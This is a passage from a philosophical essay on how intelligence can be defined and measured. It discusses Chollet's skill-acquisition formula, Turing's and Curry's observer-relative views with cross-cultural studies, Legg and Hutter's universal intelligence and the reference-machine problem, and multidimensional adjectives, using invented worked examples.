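The AI researcher François Chollet reached a similar view in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) by considering why high skill impresses us in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have been good at learning, and could probably have learned other things instead. We can't infer this from a machine's skill. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play well because its engineers had built in what it needed. Developers can also produce skill by supplying unlimited training data. When an engineer writes a program to solve one IQ question, the intelligence belongs to the engineer, as it does with the automatic door. Chollet compares such a program to the ink and paper on which somebody has written a proof.

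Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over some range of tasks, allowing for what the learner knew at the start, what it experienced while learning, and how far the task goes beyond that experience. In slightly simplified notation, his formula is:

I = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ p × GD / (P + E) ]

The average runs over the *scope*, which is the set of tasks that the judge wants to consider. The other terms are:

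- ω is the *value* of the task, or how much it matters to the judge that a subject can do it.
- θ is the *skill threshold*, the level at which somebody counts as having learned the task.
- p is the probability of a particular *curriculum*, meaning one course that the training might take. The sum (Σ) covers only the curricula that bring the learner up to the threshold, so a learner who fails half the time loses half the credit.
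- P stands for *priors*, the share of the solution that the learner has before training.
- E stands for *experience*, the relevant information that the learner receives in training and did not already have.
- GD stands for *generalisation difficulty*, the share of the solution that is still missing after we take account of the learner's starting knowledge and the simplest way of doing perfectly in training.

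To measure shares of a solution, Chollet treats everything as computer programs. Let S be the shortest program that performs the task at the threshold, and let H(S) be its length. H(S | X) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when given X. If L₀ is the learner at the start, Lₜ the learner at step t, Dₜ the data that arrive at that step, and R the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training, then:

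P = [H(S) − H(S | L₀)] / H(S)

E = Σₜ [H(S | Lₜ) − H(S | Lₜ, Dₜ)] / H(S)

GD = H(S | R, L₀) / H(S)

Generalisation difficulty is the least intuitive of these. A task is hard in this sense when the simplest rule that fits past examples does not prepare the learner for new ones. Chollet illustrates this with points on a line. In training, a learner sees that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if greater than zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is labelled "true". Storing both examples and copying the label of the nearest one would give the right answer, though it requires a longer program.

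Now suppose that Maya and Oliver take up an unfamiliar board game. The shortest program that plays it well enough is 1,000 bits long, and what they both know already would supply 200 of those bits. They attend the same ten lessons, which contain another 600 bits between them. The last 200 bits are not in the lessons at all. Maya plays well enough after going through the lessons once. Oliver retains nothing the first two times and everything the third time, so the same 600 bits are new to him three times over. A third player, Nadia, has played a very similar game. She starts with 800 bits, gets 150 from three lessons, and has 50 left to find. If we set ω, θ and p to 1, the results are:

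| Learner | P | E | GD | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Oliver | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Nadia | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.05 | about 0.05 |

All three now play equally well. Maya's score is two and a half times Oliver's because they started with the same knowledge and she needed a third of the practice. Nadia needed the fewest lessons but has the lowest score. A teacher who didn't know about the other game would have thought she was the quickest learner, and Hand's description of aptitude doesn't explicitly account for prior knowledge.

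Still, it seems wrong for Nadia to lose marks for knowing something useful. Her low score means that this game is a poor test of how well she learns. Chollet partly avoids the problem by recommending that we compare only subjects with similar prior knowledge.

### Problems with the formula

The numbers in the example are invented, and nobody could replace them with real ones. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, points out that no program can compute the length of the shortest program for every case, or even stay within a fixed margin of it. The lengths also depend on the programming language. If GD is 1/100 in one language, and another language adds a million to both lengths, GD becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is almost 1, so the same task goes from very easy to almost as hard as possible. Gurevich concedes that everyone could agree to use one language, but this would not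 make the lengths computable. He regards the mathematics as inspiration rather than a foundation, which seems right. The idea of allowing for priors and experience is useful even if we can only estimate them roughly.

Chen raises two problems that would remain even if we could do the calculation. Suppose one student quickly masters 90 per cent of a subject and then slows down, while another starts slowly but overtakes her near the end. Chollet can say which of them learns more efficiently only by choosing a skill threshold, and a different threshold may reverse the answer.

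Chen also objects that, according to many studies, children learn better than adults. If intelligence were ease of learning, it should then decline with age, which is not how we normally think of it. Hand can reply that children's advantage need not extend to theory-intensive activities such as law. The objection is harder for Chollet to answer, because adults usually know more to begin with, and his formula gives less credit for learning that builds on relevant knowledge. Both could say that we normally compare children with other children, but Chollet wants a measure that also works between very different subjects.

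### Where Hand and Chollet differ

Hand is trying to say what the word "intelligence" means in English, while Chollet wants a definition that is useful for research and says that many others may be valid. Gurevich doubts that the everyday notion reduces to efficient learning, though he accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. He also quotes the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who asked what real phenomenon Chollet's model is supposed to capture. Based on Hand's account, it may be the difference that teachers notice between pupils like Maya and pupils like Oliver.

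Hand and Chollet differ most over which activities count. Hand thinks the meaning of the word "intelligent" settles this, so learning football easily makes Tim sporty, not intelligent. Chollet lets the judge choose the range of tasks, so learning football easily counts if the judge includes football. A judge could also choose tasks suited to crows. For general AI, Chollet recommends the tasks that people can learn, because he thinks they are the only range we can meaningfully assess at present.

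Hand and Chollet also draw different conclusions from the fact that finished skill is not enough to show intelligence. Hand gives up on tests, while Chollet tries to design better ones, with tasks that neither the subjects nor their developers know in advance, limited practice, and an explicit list of the knowledge the test assumes. Chollet's approach is more promising where subjects can be given the same starting point, but a teacher who has known a pupil for years will have seen her learn many more kinds of things than any test includes.

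Chollet's freedom to choose the tasks has a drawback, because he also says the value of one range of tasks over another is entirely subjective. If Maya learns languages faster and Oliver learns to repair engines faster, two judges could agree on every detail of how both learned and still disagree about which is more intelligent.

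## Intelligence as relative to whoever judges

In Chollet's view, researchers choose which tasks matter before they measure anything. Curry goes further and thinks that whether somebody is intelligent at all depends partly on who is judging. Turing suggested something similar about machines in 1948.

### Turing's emotional concept

Turing titled the last section of *Intelligent Machinery*, his report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, "Intelligence as an emotional concept". In it, he says that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, or can see little plan behind it, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence". So one person may think a machine intelligent while another, who has found out the rules it follows, does not.

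Turing then describes a small experiment with chess. He had no computer that could play, so he used a *paper machine*, which is a person who works out each move by following written instructions with pencil and paper. A rather poor chess player plays against the paper machine and against another poor player, without knowing which is which. Turing said he had done an experiment much like this one, and that the player may find it quite difficult to tell the opponents apart. Somebody who had read the instructions would have no such difficulty, because he could predict the paper machine's moves.

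Readers disagree about what Turing meant by "emotional". Proudfoot (2022), in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, doubts that he was merely pointing out that a judgement needs a judge, because that is true of all judgements and he wrote as if intelligence were special. Peter Millican and Bernardo Gonçalves think he was warning against prejudice, since many people in the 1940s disliked the idea of an electronic brain. Proudfoot replies that Turing later based a test of intelligence on what an observer imagines, which would be strange if he thought imagining intelligence was simply a mistake.

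Proudfoot herself reads Turing as making the observer's reaction part of the concept of intelligence, as some philosophers do with colour. On their view, a tomato is red if it looks red to people with normal eyesight in normal light. Similarly, a computer is intelligent if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator who can question it on almost any subject and has to tell it apart from a human being. Proudfoot adds that Turing offered this as only one way for a machine to count as intelligent, since he accepted that an intelligent machine might fail the test.

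If she is right, Turing's standard depends on judges but is not relative to each judge. It depends on how the machine strikes the average interrogator, so a gullible interrogator can be wrong about the machine, just as a colour-blind shopper can be wrong about the colour of a tomato. Shlomo Danziger takes Turing to mean that a machine is intelligent if society sees it as intelligent, which is closer to a relative standard. But this reading fits badly with Turing's view that settling the matter by an opinion poll would be absurd.

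The comparison with colour has a weakness. We trust people's judgements of colour most when conditions help them see well, but the average interrogator must not be an expert on machines. This rule excludes the person who has found out how the machine works, who seems to know more about it than anyone else. The rule may be reasonable if experts would recognise a machine by some quirk unrelated to intelligence, but an expert might also notice something that should change everyone's mind about whether the machine is intelligent.

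We can sometimes predict what people will do without thinking less of them. A chess champion can often predict a strong opponent's move because it is the best one on the board. We are less impressed when we can predict a move from a rule the player would have followed even if it had led to disaster.

One of Turing's two observers knows the rules and the other doesn't, so we could say that the better informed one is right. The example therefore doesn't show that the standard varies from judge to judge. Curry's teacher and uncle are meant to be a clearer case, because they could agree on all the facts.

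### Curry's argument

Curry starts by noting that people who call somebody smart may be predicting or explaining what she does, but may also be praising her or trying to influence her. People in every culture studied have some notion of intelligence and connect it with earned success. Their ideas of intelligence vary with their ideas of success. In one American study that Curry cites, white and Asian parents who stressed school results tended to think of intelligence as mainly analytical, whereas Latino parents who stressed success with other people thought of it as mainly social. The Chewa people of Zambia treat obedience and cooperation as central to intelligence, and these traits help the community succeed as well as the individual.

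According to Curry, all these conceptions hold that an intelligent person is good at solving intellectual problems, and better at it than most other people. He calls these problems *puzzles*, but uses the term broadly. People with "street smarts", for example, are good at making quick money and at working out what is going on around them.

Curry agrees with Ryle that intelligence is a disposition, because people who call a politician smart are not speculating about the mechanisms in her brain. He also draws on Ryle's student Daniel Dennett, who observed that we often predict what people will do by assuming that they have certain beliefs and desires and will act sensibly on them. Dennett called this taking the *intentional stance*, and held that to have beliefs and desires is just to be usefully predictable in this way. Curry thinks that, similarly, to be intelligent is to be someone it is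 useful to treat as intelligent, whether to predict, explain, evaluate or influence what she does.

In Curry's view, people's ability to solve problems is real whoever is watching, so intelligence is not only in the judge's imagination. The judge's model of an intelligent person determines which abilities count as intelligence. The word "weed" works similarly. A dandelion has deep roots and spreads its seeds whatever anyone thinks of it, but it is a weed to a gardener who wants a lawn and a crop to one who grows it for salad.

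Finally, Curry argues that the alternative implies that ordinary people are systematically wrong. If intelligence were the kind of ability that schools reward, people in Usenge would be wrong whenever they called an illiterate school-leaver smart. Yet they successfully use such judgements to predict what children will do and decide how to raise them, so he sees no justification for calling them mistaken.

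The psychologist Robert Sternberg had already defined intelligence as the ability to succeed in life by one's own standards, within one's own culture. Curry thinks this gives too much weight to the standards of the person being judged, because we often judge people by standards they don't share. An American teacher can assess a child in Usenge by the standards of an American school while recognising that the child's uncle uses different ones. Curry concludes that the child is intelligent for her uncle and unintelligent for the teacher, and that both are objective facts about her.

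### Better than whom, and at what?

Curry's definition makes intelligence relative to other people, because it compares the subject with them, and to the judge's values, because the judge decides which problems are worth solving. Suppose Akinyi, a girl in Usenge, can identify 17 of 20 herbal remedies and knows 6 of 20 English words on a list. Most children in her village know about 12 remedies and 10 words. In another village, most know 19 remedies and 4 words.

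| | Compared with her own village | Compared with the other village |
|---|---|---|
| Her uncle, who values remedies | Better than most | Worse than most |
| The teacher, who values English | Worse than most | Better than most |

Only the comparison class changes along a row, and only the judge's values change down a column. Anyone could check each of the four verdicts by testing the children, so once we fix the problems and the comparison class, the verdict no longer depends on the judge. But the judge may also influence the comparison class. Curry writes that smart people solve puzzles better than most of their peers, and the uncle and the teacher may disagree about who Akinyi's peers are.

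Judges can also change the people they judge. Curry says that parents in Usenge press promising children to leave school and find an apprenticeship, while American parents sign theirs up for classes that prepare them for college entrance tests. Each community then gets more of the kind of intelligence it was looking for. Intelligence differs in this way from the flavour of a dish, which doesn't change when people call it delicious.

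### Studies of what people mean

In 1979 the psychologist Ulric Neisser proposed that we judge intelligence by comparing people with a *prototype*, an imagined typical case. He took the idea from Eleanor Rosch, who had studied how people sort ordinary things into categories. A robin, for example, is closer to most people's prototype of a bird than a penguin is. Neisser thought no single feature makes somebody intelligent. One person may resemble the prototype because she talks brilliantly, and another because he plans carefully and is hard to fool, though the two have little else in common. He concluded that intelligence is a resemblance between a real person and an imaginary one, rather than a quality inside the real person.

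According to *Conceptions of Intelligence*, Cynthia Berg and Sternberg held that we estimate how intelligent somebody is by how closely they match their own culture's prototype. On this view, the teacher should judge Akinyi by Usenge's prototype, whereas Curry allows the teacher to use her own.

Sternberg, Barbara Conway, Jerry Ketron and Morty Bernstein tested the prototype view in three experiments published in 1981. They asked people at a railway station, in a supermarket and in a college library to list behaviour typical of intelligence, academic intelligence, everyday intelligence or unintelligence. Laypeople and experts on intelligence then rated how characteristic the listed behaviours were. The laypeople's answers fell into three groups, which the psychologists called practical problem-solving, verbal ability and social competence. In the last experiment, laypeople read descriptions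 of how fictitious people behaved and rated how intelligent each person was. The results indicated that the laypeople were using prototypes, which were quite similar to the experts'. People whose descriptions of their own behaviour came close to the ideal also tended to do better on an IQ test.

These results fit Neisser's proposal but don't establish it. The readers knew only how the fictitious people behaved, so they may simply have added points for each intelligent-sounding item and subtracted points for each stupid one. That would produce much the same ratings as a comparison with an imagined person. The close agreement between experts and laypeople also shows that conceptions of intelligence need not differ much within a culture.

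Studies elsewhere have found larger differences. *On Human Intelligence* describes a 1997 study by Shih-ying Yang and Sternberg of conceptions of intelligence in Taiwan. They used *factor analysis*, a statistical method for finding which answers tend to go together, and found five groups. One was a general cognitive ability much like the one Western tests measure. The others were understanding other people, understanding oneself, intellectual self-assertion (roughly, showing one's cleverness) and intellectual self-effacement (roughly, keeping quiet about it). Self-effacement has no obvious counterpart among the three American groups.

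But a 1994 study of Chinese conceptions of intelligence had found only three groups: verbal reasoning, nonverbal reasoning and rote memory. The two studies' results may differ because they surveyed different people, used different methods or were done at different times. Such factors could also contribute to the difference between Taiwan and the United States, so we shouldn't attribute all of it to culture.

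*The organisation of Luo conceptions of intelligence* (Grigorenko and colleagues, 2001) starts with the words that Luo people in rural Kenya use to describe intelligence. It identifies four main concepts: *rieko* (roughly, knowledge and skill), *luoro* (respect), *winjo* (understanding how to handle practical problems) and *paro* (initiative). These seemed to form two broader groups, one cognitive and the other social and emotional. Peers, teachers and other adults in the community rated children on these qualities, and the researchers compared the ratings with ability tests and school results.

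The four may not all be conceptions of intelligence. An English speaker would normally call a respectful child well behaved, and might not think her any cleverer for it. If the researchers had translated only *rieko* as "intelligence", the Luo and English conceptions would look much more alike. This matters for Curry's argument because people can use different words for different qualities without disagreeing about any of them.

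Curry's main example comes from another Kenyan study, *The relationship between academic and practical intelligence* (Sternberg, 2001), which tested what 85 children aged 12 to 15 knew about the herbal medicines that villagers use against illness. According to Curry, more than 95 per cent of children in Usenge have parasitic illnesses, and they use such medicines to treat themselves and others. The children's knowledge of the medicines had no correlation with their scores on a test of abstract reasoning, and those who knew more about the medicines tended to score lower on a test of English vocabulary.

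The researchers attributed this to the little value many families place on formal schooling, and to some people's refusal to take a studious child as an apprentice. This shows that a child can be strong in one kind of ability and weak in the other, and that villagers may have good reason to prefer one of them. But the children's test scores don't show which children the villagers would call intelligent, because they don't measure how anyone uses the word. The uncle and the teacher are Curry's own illustrations, so we can only guess what real people in their position would say to each other.

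There is also evidence of a common core. Sternberg and Kaufman's *Human Abilities* compares two occasions, 65 years apart, on which psychologists asked experts to define intelligence. Both times the experts stressed the ability to learn and to adapt to one's surroundings. The later group added the ability to understand and control one's own thinking. Curry thinks that many people's models of intelligence, and perhaps everyone's, include solving familiar problems correctly and quickly learning to solve new ones.

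### Relativity or disagreement?

Something isn't relative just because people have different conceptions of it. People have had different ideas about the shape of the Earth, but its shape did not depend on who was judging it. So someone who thinks intelligence is objective could say that Akinyi's uncle has noticed a real skill and given it the wrong name.

Curry replies that the uncle's judgements work too well to be mistaken. But judgements can be useful and still be wrong. People who believed that the Sun went round the Earth could predict when it would rise. If the uncle correctly predicts that Akinyi will be a good healer, this shows that he is right about her knowledge of remedies, but not whether that knowledge is intelligence.

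The uncle and the teacher may instead be talking about different things. If so, they don't contradict each other, just as two people on the phone don't when one says it is morning in Kenya and the other says it is evening in California. Whether they mean the same thing depends on how words get their meaning, as *An Historical Causal-Chain Theory of Conceptions of Intelligence* (2023) helps to explain. If each speaker's prototype fixes what "intelligent" means, people with different prototypes mean different things. If speakers instead inherit the meaning through a chain of earlier users, as philosophers have suggested for names, they could mean the same thing but have different beliefs about it.

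The psychologist Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences offers a simpler way to reconcile the two judges. Gardner thinks there are eight intelligences, including musical and linguistic intelligence, and that everybody has each of them to some degree. On this view, Akinyi could have a lot of one ability and little of another. The uncle and the teacher could then disagree only about which ability matters more, and intelligence would not be relative to either of them.

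Curry replies that people disagree about which abilities belong on the list, not only about how much weight each should get. This is a good reply when people use the word "intelligent" on its own. A teacher who says that Akinyi is good with plants but not intelligent doesn't count her knowledge of plants as intelligence at all. But when people distinguish "book smarts" from "street smarts", Curry's relativism has much less to explain, because both judges can accept that Akinyi has little of the first and plenty of the second.

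To find out which account is right, we would have to see how judges with different standards respond to each other. Suppose the teacher spends a week with the family, learns everything the uncle knows about Akinyi, and agrees to compare her only with children in the village. She might change her mind, say that she meant only schoolwork, or keep her verdict and insist that the uncle was wrong. In the studies of lay conceptions, people said separately what they counted as intelligent. Their answers varied, as we would expect on any of these accounts.

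### Can a judge be wrong?

On Curry's account, a verdict about intelligence is not automatically true, because judges can be wrong about what the subject can do. There is therefore a point in thinking carefully before calling someone intelligent. Suppose Akinyi's sister has been whispering the names of the plants to her. Akinyi's uncle is then mistaken by his own standard, since Akinyi lacks the knowledge he admires. Curry does not say this explicitly, but it follows from his claim that the abilities exist whether or not anyone is judging them.

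Curry also denies that "literally anything goes". Someone who thought the tallest child in the village must be the most intelligent because of her height would have no model of intelligence at all, rather than an unusual one, because being tall does not solve any problems. This limit is fairly loose, though, because Curry accepts that what counts as a puzzle depends on the context. Almost any admired ability could qualify if somebody regarded it as a way of solving an intellectual problem.

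It is harder to say whether a judge can be wrong about which problems are worth solving. Curry (2025) argues that a description of somebody's mind can be true without being a good one to use. His main example is IQ, which he thinks measures a real group of abilities but is rarely the most worthwhile thing to know about a person. In 1926 the psychologist Catherine Cox estimated the IQs of famous people from their biographies, and gave the novelist Cervantes about 105 and the philosopher Leibniz at least 185. Curry calls these estimates spurious, but says that even correct ones would obscure more about the two minds than they revealed. Similarly, the teacher could be right that Akinyi is unintelligent by the teacher's standard and still be paying attention to the wrong thing.

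This reply does not fit how people usually change their minds. If the teacher came to see how much skill it takes to treat a sick child with the right plant, she would probably say, "I was wrong about Akinyi. She's very intelligent." She would not normally say that Akinyi had been unintelligent by her old standard and was intelligent by her new one. But if Curry is right, the teacher's earlier verdict was true, and she is wrong to take it back.

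Curry could answer that she is really taking back her old standard, and that people seldom separate the standard from the verdict. That is possible, but it means that ordinary people misunderstand what they are doing when they argue about who is intelligent. Curry rejected the objective view because it implied that ordinary people make a systematic error, and his own view now seems to imply that they make a different one.

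## Intelligence as one quantity for all agents

If Curry is right, Akinyi's uncle and the teacher could disagree forever without either being mistaken. A measure that didn't depend on anyone's values would settle their disagreement. It would also put toddlers, crows and computer programs on the same scale, and programmers could use it to check whether a change had made a program more intelligent or only better at one game.

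Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to construct such a measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They point out that the designers of an ordinary intelligence test choose the problems and how much each one counts, and that these choices reflect culture and values. One test may emphasize logical puzzles and another language. Even designers who try to cover all the important areas of human reasoning test only what matters in human beings. Legg and Hutter wanted a starting point independent of culture and species, so they chose computation.

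### The formula

Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, after looking for what psychologists' definitions have in common. They then expressed each part of their definition mathematically.

An *agent* is whatever acts, and an *environment* is whatever it acts on. On each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a *reward*, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. Rewards take the place of instructions, much as we train a dog with treats because we can't explain to it what we want.

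In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins land, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one, which wins half the time. If the coins strongly favour heads, an intelligent player will eventually notice and start guessing two.

An agent's universal intelligence is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

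- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, stands for universal intelligence.
- π is the agent. The formula treats it as a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and earlier actions. It could be a program or a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an environment, which is a similar rule for producing observations and rewards.
- E is the set of environments that count. It contains every environment whose rule a computer could work out, as long as the rewards never add up to more than 1.
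- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on average.
- K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An idealised computer, the *reference machine*, runs these programs.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

The sum must weight some environments more than others, because there are infinitely many and equal weights would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the observations. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. If a test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for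 k = 5. Someone who answered 58 would lose the mark for choosing a needlessly complicated rule.

Legg and Hutter sometimes value following Occam's razor above success. They imagine a man who lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each. A player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player says yes without hesitation, but this time the man shoots him. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might have said no and survived. Legg and Hutter still think yes was the intelligent answer, because it was the one most likely to succeed given what the player knew. This is why their formula averages over many environments instead of looking at one result. Their view also fits our reluctance to give Morgan's dog credit for first lifting the latch by luck.

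*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The appeal does have a gap, because Occam's razor is a rule for choosing which explanation to believe when several fit the evidence, while the weights in the formula set how much success in each environment contributes to intelligence. Someone could prefer simple explanations and still think that coping with a complicated environment, such as a hospital, should count for more than winning a guessing game.

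### What the measure says about familiar cases

Legg and Hutter work out roughly how some agents would compare. An agent that acts at random does badly, because it misses even the simplest patterns. The chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low, because it earns little reward outside one environment, which is fairly complex and so has a small weight. Garry Kasparov, the champion it beat, would still play well if someone changed the rules of chess, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers rewrote it. A very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards scores higher than Deep Blue, because it can learn a little in almost any environment.

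AIXI, an imaginary agent, has the highest score. It considers every environment it might be in, weights each one as the formula does, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, partly because K, like the program lengths in Chollet's formula, cannot be computed in general. Legg and Hutter accept that their formula is a definition and not a practical test, but they suggest that a tester could estimate an agent's score by trying it in a large sample of randomly generated environments.

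The measure uses the same standard for every agent. Legg and Hutter say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not think it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. This seems right, even though the rat's ability might surprise us more.

Legg and Hutter are less sure where people would rank, and wonder whether they would score much higher than some learning programs. Much of the human brain processes sight and sound, so people may do poorly in environments made of arbitrary symbols. If people didn't score much higher, we would have good reason to doubt that the formula measures intelligence. Chen's test for replacing an everyday concept is that the new one should still work in most cases where the old one did, and people are among the clearest cases of intelligence.

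### Two machines, two rankings

Gurevich points out that program length in Chollet's formula depends on the language. The same applies here, because the choice of reference machine affects K and therefore the weights.

Suppose there are only two environments, a button game and a maze. On one reference machine, K is 3 for the button game and 5 for the maze, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A expects a reward of 0.9 in the button game and 0.1 in the maze. Agent B expects 0.5 and 1.0. Their scores are:

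A: 0.9 × 1/8 + 0.1 × 1/32 ≈ 0.116

B: 0.5 × 1/8 + 1.0 × 1/32 ≈ 0.094

A is therefore more intelligent. But another reference machine might have a short command for mazes and none for buttons, so that K is 5 for the button game and 3 for the maze. The scores are then:

A: 0.9 × 1/32 + 0.1 × 1/8 ≈ 0.041

B: 0.5 × 1/32 + 1.0 × 1/8 ≈ 0.141

Now B is more than three times as intelligent as A, though both agents would behave exactly as before.

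Mathematicians usually don't worry much about the choice of machine. Any universal machine can imitate any other with a translation program, so switching machines adds at most the length of that program to K. An extra 20 bits hardly matters for an object whose complexity is a million bits. But the formula puts K in an exponent, so 20 extra bits divide an environment's weight by about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the machine can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent, but they still list "objective" among the measure's properties. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if we choose only between simple machines.

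Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be. They allowed any weights that a universal machine could produce, not just exact powers of two. Suppose AIXI, built with one set of weights, would start by going left. In one environment, going left on the first move brings a reward of 0 for ever, while any other first move brings the full reward for ever. Some universal machine gives this environment 99 per cent of the total weight and divides the rest among all the others. Under that machine's weights, AIXI, supposedly the perfect agent, scores at most 0.01 out of 1, while every agent that starts by going right scores at least 0.99.

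Leike and Hutter also proved that any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the top score on some machine. Such a machine gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent keeps to a particular policy, but permanently punishes any departure from it. They concluded that intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense is "entirely subjective".

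Such weights can also harm an agent that uses them as its own beliefs. A program that predicts the next number in a sequence finds out after each prediction whether it was right, so bad assumptions cause only a limited number of mistakes. But an agent that expects disaster if it leaves a path may never leave it, and so never learn that leaving was safe.

These machines seem rigged, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. The physicist Markus Müller tried to identify them by how easily machines imitate one another, but his method gave no answer. Another proposal is to allow only machines that need just short programs to translate to and from some standard machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that we would then have to choose the standard machine. The proposal would also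 allow some bad machines. One of Leike and Hutter's examples needs at most seven extra bits to run any program written for the standard machine, yet it makes an agent stick to an arbitrary policy unless the agent expects less than 1 per cent of the possible reward.

If researchers agreed on a machine, an agent's score would no longer depend on who was judging, but the same is true of Curry's account once we fix the problems and the comparison class. Legg and Hutter hoped to do without a judge who decides what matters, but somebody still has to choose the machine for their formula. That choice can have the same effect as a preference for herbal remedies over English vocabulary, though it is easier to overlook.

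### More intelligent without a number

Without weights, we can still rank some agents. Suppose a third agent, C, expects a reward of 0.9 in the button game and 1.0 in the maze. C does at least as well as A in both and better in one, so it beats A whatever weights we choose. It beats B for the same reason. But we can't rank A against B without weights, because each does better than the other in one of the two environments.

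This way of comparing things is a *partial ordering*. It ranks A above B only if A is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one, so some pairs have no ranking.

We can't rank A and B, but that doesn't mean they are equally intelligent. If they were, the slightest improvement in A should put it ahead. But if A improves from 0.90 to 0.91 in the button game, B still does far better in the maze, and we still can't rank them.

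A partial ordering is only useful if we limit the range of environments. Leike and Hutter proved that if we include every computable environment, no agent ranks above another. If two agents ever act differently, some environment rewards one of them forever from that point and punishes the other. So we have to exclude some environments or weight them. In everyday life we exclude nearly all of them. We judge people on conversation, sums and broken latches, and ignore environments such as one that punishes anyone whose first step is to the left.

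Ryle objected in 1974 to treating intelligence as a quantity. He thought asking how much intelligence someone has is like asking how much efficiency there is in British Railways, not like asking how much water is in a reservoir. We can compare this year's trains with last year's, or with Belgian trains, for punctuality, accidents or how easy the timetable is to read, but these comparisons don't add up to an amount of efficiency. Ryle added that we can't sensibly ask how much of the efficiency comes from nationalisation and how much from electricity. We can measure each stream's share of a reservoir because all the streams contribute water, but nationalisation and electricity don't contribute amounts of the same thing. He thought people make the same mistake when they argue about how much of someone's intelligence comes from nature and how much from upbringing.

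One railway can be more efficient than another even though, as Ryle rightly says, a railway has no stock of efficiency. If Belgian trains are more punctual, have fewer accidents and run to a clearer timetable, they are plainly better on these measures taken together. We can also construct a total from unlike things if we have a good reason for the weights. A price index combines bread, rent and bus fares, weighting each by what households spend on it. To do this for intelligence, we would need a comparable basis for the weights.

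### How adjectives combine dimensions

Linguists have studied other words that raise this problem. Sassoon (2013), in *A Typology of Multidimensional Adjectives*, contrasts "long" with "healthy". A film can be long in time and a rope long in space, but nobody combines the two lengths. "Healthy" covers blood pressure, pulse, blood sugar and other things at once, so it makes sense to ask "healthy in what respect?" We can also say that Anna is healthy except for her blood pressure, whereas "tall except for her legs" is odd.

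"Intelligent" is more like "healthy" in that we can call a friend intelligent in every respect, or intelligent except about money. But one serious illness is normally enough to make a person unhealthy, while one foolish habit doesn't make a person unintelligent.

One person can be healthier than another despite having a lower average across several measures of health. In an example from the lecture slides *Multidimensional adjectives*, Dan has a higher average than Sam, but Dan is sick and Sam is healthy, so we say that Sam is healthier. Sassoon, in *The type of adjectives*, proposes that words like "healthy" involve counting the respects in which something does well enough, rather than adding up how well it does in each. If "intelligent" works like this, someone who is fairly good at everything may be more intelligent than a brilliant mathematician who is hopeless at most other things, even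 if the mathematician has the higher average.

Counting can fail to produce a scale at all. Suppose we rate Priya, Quentin and Rosa from 1 to 3 for memory, reasoning and language, and call one person more intelligent than another if they are better in most respects:

| | Memory | Reasoning | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Quentin | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Rosa | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Priya beats Quentin in memory and reasoning. Quentin beats Rosa in memory and language. But Rosa beats Priya in reasoning and language, so the comparisons form a cycle.

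D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, compare this with voting, where the same kind of circle can arise. Each dimension gives a ranking, as each voter does. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three candidates, no voting rule can turn individual rankings into a collective one while meeting a few conditions that seem reasonable, such as that no single voter always gets their way. D'Ambrosio and Hedden show that a similar problem can arise for adjectives with several dimensions. We can avoid it by accepting that some pairs have no order, by allowing circles, or by comparing amounts across dimensions as well as rankings within each. Legg and Hutter take the last option by measuring success in every environment with the same kind of reward.

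Amounts on different dimensions may be hard to compare. We might only be able to rank agents on one ability, but measure another in seconds. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, argue that we can still combine such dimensions if we take a more flexible view of measurement. But we would still have to decide which combination is right. According to D'Ambrosio and Hedden, several are often acceptable, which makes comparisons vague.

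This improves on a strict partial ordering. Suppose a jay can remember more hiding places for nuts than any person. By the strict rule, nobody is more intelligent than the jay, because the jay is better at something. But all sensible weights may put an ordinary adult above the jay, which would make the comparison clear. Sensible weights may rank a good chemist and a good novelist differently, leaving the comparison between them unclear. That seems to match how people use "more intelligent".

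### Strange intelligence

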